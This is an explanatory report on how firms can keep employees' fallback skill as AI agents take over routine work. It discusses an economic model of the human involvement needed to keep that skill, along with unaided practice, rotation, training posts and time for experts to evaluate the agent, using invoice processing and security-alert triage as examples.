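Singh, Ghosh and Dai built an economic model of *fallback skill*, meaning employees' ability to do or correct the work when the AI fails. They derived from it a formula for how involved employees must be to keep this skill from declining.

Let *h* be the share of the work in which people stay involved, and *p* the probability that the AI fails. The model assumes that people learn by being involved in work where the AI sometimes fails, so their skill grows in proportion to *f* × *p* × *h*, where *f* is the rate of learning. Skill fades when people leave the work to the AI, in proportion to *g* × (1 − *h*), where *g* is the rate of forgetting. Both sides also depend on how often the AI works and how far the person's skill is below the AI's, but those factors cancel. Skill holds steady when learning equals forgetting:

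*f* × *p* × *h* = *g* × (1 − *h*)

Solving for *h* gives:

*h* = *g* ÷ (*f* × *p* + *g*)

If people learn and forget at the same rate (*f* = *g*), they need to stay involved in 77% of the work when the AI fails 30% of the time, and in 91% when it fails 10% of the time. A more reliable AI therefore requires more human involvement to maintain the same skill, because people have fewer failures to learn from.

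Bauer uses the formula to recommend that a radiology department reserve about nine in ten scans for doctors to read first. Bauer has a commercial interest in this conclusion, disclosing in the paper that he or she runs a compliance advisory firm and wrote and published a practitioners' book that draws on this research. Bauer also set the rates of learning and forgetting by judgement, from published evidence that gives only a rough idea of their size.

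In Bauer's original model, *h* is the share of cases that people work themselves instead of approving the machine's output. Singh, Ghosh and Dai's recommendation also counts closer review and more frequent escalation to a person, so 91% does not mean that clerks must process nine in ten invoices by hand.

The assumption about learning has a larger effect on the answer. A clerk learns about the castings supplier's late bills by handling its ordinary invoices, whether or not the agent would have got them right. Bauer considers this possibility by letting a correct case teach a fraction *k* as much as a failure, which changes the formula to:

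*h* = *g* ÷ (*f* × (*p* + *k* × (1 − *p*)) + *g*)

With equal rates of learning and forgetting, the two formulas give:

| AI's failure rate | Only failures teach (*k* = 0) | A correct case teaches half as much (*k* = 0.5) | A correct case teaches as much (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 61% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 65% | 50% |
| 1.33%, as for the invoice agent | 99% | 66% | 50% |

If correct cases teach half as much as failures, the AI's reliability hardly matters, and Bauer's figure for radiology falls from 92% to 67%. Halving the assumed rate of forgetting instead lowers the figure only to 85%. Bauer thinks correct cases teach almost nothing compared with failures (*k* is close to zero), citing a study in which inexperienced doctors rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, but only 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study shows how badly a wrong suggestion can mislead people,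 but it doesn't measure what they learn from checking a correct one. Under one alternative assumption that Singh, Ghosh and Dai tried, people learn by working alongside a functioning AI, and the required share doesn't depend on its reliability.

The formula has two more weaknesses as a guide for a firm. It measures practice as a share of a fixed workload, but a clerk who handles 50 invoices a month by hand gets the same practice whether the agent handles 500 others or 10,000. In the model, anyone at least as good as the AI also keeps their skill without practice, so it doesn't account for skill loss among the manufacturer's best clerks, whose skill the firm most needs to keep.

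The manufacturer would be unwise to use it to set a target. On Bauer's reading of *h*, the invoice agent's failure rate of 1.33% means clerks would have to process about 9,870 of the 10,000 monthly invoices themselves, leaving about 130 for the agent. If each invoice took 12 minutes, the clerks would need nearly 2,000 hours a month, or the work of 13 full-time clerks.

The model is more persuasive about incentives. As failures become rarer, a profit-seeking firm expects to need its employees as a fallback less often, so it gives them less practice, even though they may need more to keep their skills. In the model's last period, there is no future to prepare for, so the firm gives no practice to anyone less capable than the AI. A manager who expects to change jobs within a year is in a similar position, because practice takes hours now and the benefit goes to a successor.

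### Whether agents can preserve knowledge

Firms lost knowledge long before they had agents. When the clerk who understands the castings supplier retires, the firm loses the explanation for the late bills unless somebody has written it down. Clerks with a queue of invoices seldom write anything down, but an agent gives them a reason to, because it will use their notes the next day.

Banstola and colleagues saw several analysts at a university write their own routines into an agent's editable instructions, including the order of the checks and when to abandon a line of inquiry. They kept named versions and switched between them. The analysts had always investigated the same kind of alert in different ways. Some looked up every outside address first, while others identified the device and stopped as soon as they found an innocent explanation. Colleagues could now in principle read and compare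 the written routines, which had previously existed only in each analyst's head. Most of the analysts are students who stay for one or two years, so a written routine could remain available after its author left.

The manufacturer already adds a rule to the rubric after every dispute between graders. It could also have clerks give a reason whenever they correct a memo, and have the agent show that reason when the same supplier's next invoice arrives. After a year, a new clerk could for the first time read why the firm treats each awkward supplier as it does.

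Corrections without written reasons preserve much less knowledge. When the university's analysts deleted a recommendation, the record showed what they had decided but not why. A sentence saying that students at the university often open such tunnels would explain the 15 tunnel alerts, but somebody has to think of writing it.

Written reasons also go out of date. If the castings supplier changes foundries and starts billing promptly, an agent that follows the old note will query every invoice. Amazon had a similar problem when an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki. Somebody who still deals with the supplier has to notice the change and correct the note.

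Agents can help a firm keep its rules, its reasons and a list of whom to ask. They are much less likely to preserve the skill of noticing that something is odd, because people need practice for that. A clerk can read every note on delivery fraud and still miss a forged signature.

### Practice without the agent

Singh, Ghosh and Dai list measures that institutions use to keep people involved: settings without AI, a minimum number of cases people must complete before they get access to AI, access in stages, and having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. They name one company as an example, Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. This requires few resources and gives newcomers practice at deciding what the question is. The original account of Shell's practice comes from BCG, and they report no results from it.

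The manufacturer could give each of its ten clerks 30 invoices a month to work from the papers, with the agent's memo hidden. At 12 minutes each, this takes 60 hours and covers 3% of the invoices. Nobody knows whether 3% is enough, so the firm has to measure the clerks' accuracy. It tests all ten clerks on the same set of old invoices before it releases the agent, and on new ones of similar difficulty every quarter. If clerks get about 95% right, the margin of error on a quarter's 900 invoices is about 1.4 percentage points either way for the whole department. For a single clerk with 90 invoices, it is about 4.5 points.

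A random selection would be mostly easy invoices, so half of each clerk's 30 should be awkward cases, such as short deliveries and credit notes. Where the clerks' answers differ from the agent's, they also give the experts cases worth examining.

Once or twice a year, the firm can switch the agent off for a day to check whether employees remember how to do the work and whether there are enough of them. About 475 invoices arrive on an average working day. Ten clerks working seven and a half hours each could process 375 of them at 12 minutes apiece, leaving 100 waiting. It is better to discover a lack of staff or knowledge on a planned day than during a week-long outage at the vendor.

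### Rotation and training posts

Rotation means moving employees between jobs for weeks or months at a time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it mainly to protect attention, but it could also spread knowledge. A clerk who spends a month with the second site's warehouse will learn who signs for goods there and whom to phone afterwards. The drawback is that the clerk is a beginner for most of that month. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that experts rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language. A clerk on rotation should therefore do the new job by hand before using any agent that does it.

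Training posts are the most expensive measure and the hardest to replace. Suppose the manufacturer hires two trainees who process invoices by hand for their first six months, taking 20 minutes per invoice. Together they would handle about 900 invoices a month, all of which the agent could have prepared, so nearly all of their pay is an investment in later years. Limiting the university's agent to experienced analysts works in a similar way, although the researchers did so to reduce the chance that analysts would miss the agent's errors.

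An old objection to paying for general training is that trainees may leave once they are useful, and another employer then gets the benefit. Singh, Ghosh and Dai show that firms can still have a reason to offer such training when people choose employers partly for the skills they will gain. In their model, firms that all pay the same standard wages compete by offering work that builds skill, and they do so most for people who are already fairly capable. The result is theoretical and depends on how strongly people care about learning, and nobody has tested it on accounts clerks. It suggests that ambitious people will be hard to recruit for a job that consists only of approving an agent's memos.

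### Time for experts to evaluate

The people best able to judge the agent are usually the people every other department wants to consult. At the manufacturer, marking the monthly sample of live memos takes about 133 hours. If two experts share the work, each spends about 67 hours on it, or nearly half of a working month, not counting retests or disputes over the rubric. GitLab advises widening an agent's autonomy only as far as people can verify its work, but this guidance is of little use if those people have no time. The firm should write these hours into the experts' job descriptions and find someone else to do the work they give up.

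Two experts are also too few, because if one leaves and the other falls ill, nobody can settle whether a new kind of delivery note is acceptable. The manufacturer could have a third clerk mark part of each month's sample alongside them and discuss the disagreements, which would train a successor through work the firm needs anyway. The experts, too, should handle their share of invoices without the agent, because only marking memos gives them no more practice at the underlying work than the clerks get.

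The owner should decide in advance what to do if the clerks' unaided accuracy falls. If it dropped from 95% to 90% and stayed there for two quarters, for example, the agent could stop preparing memos for short deliveries until the clerks had relearned how to handle those deliveries. The firm needs to act while it still employs someone who can teach the clerks.
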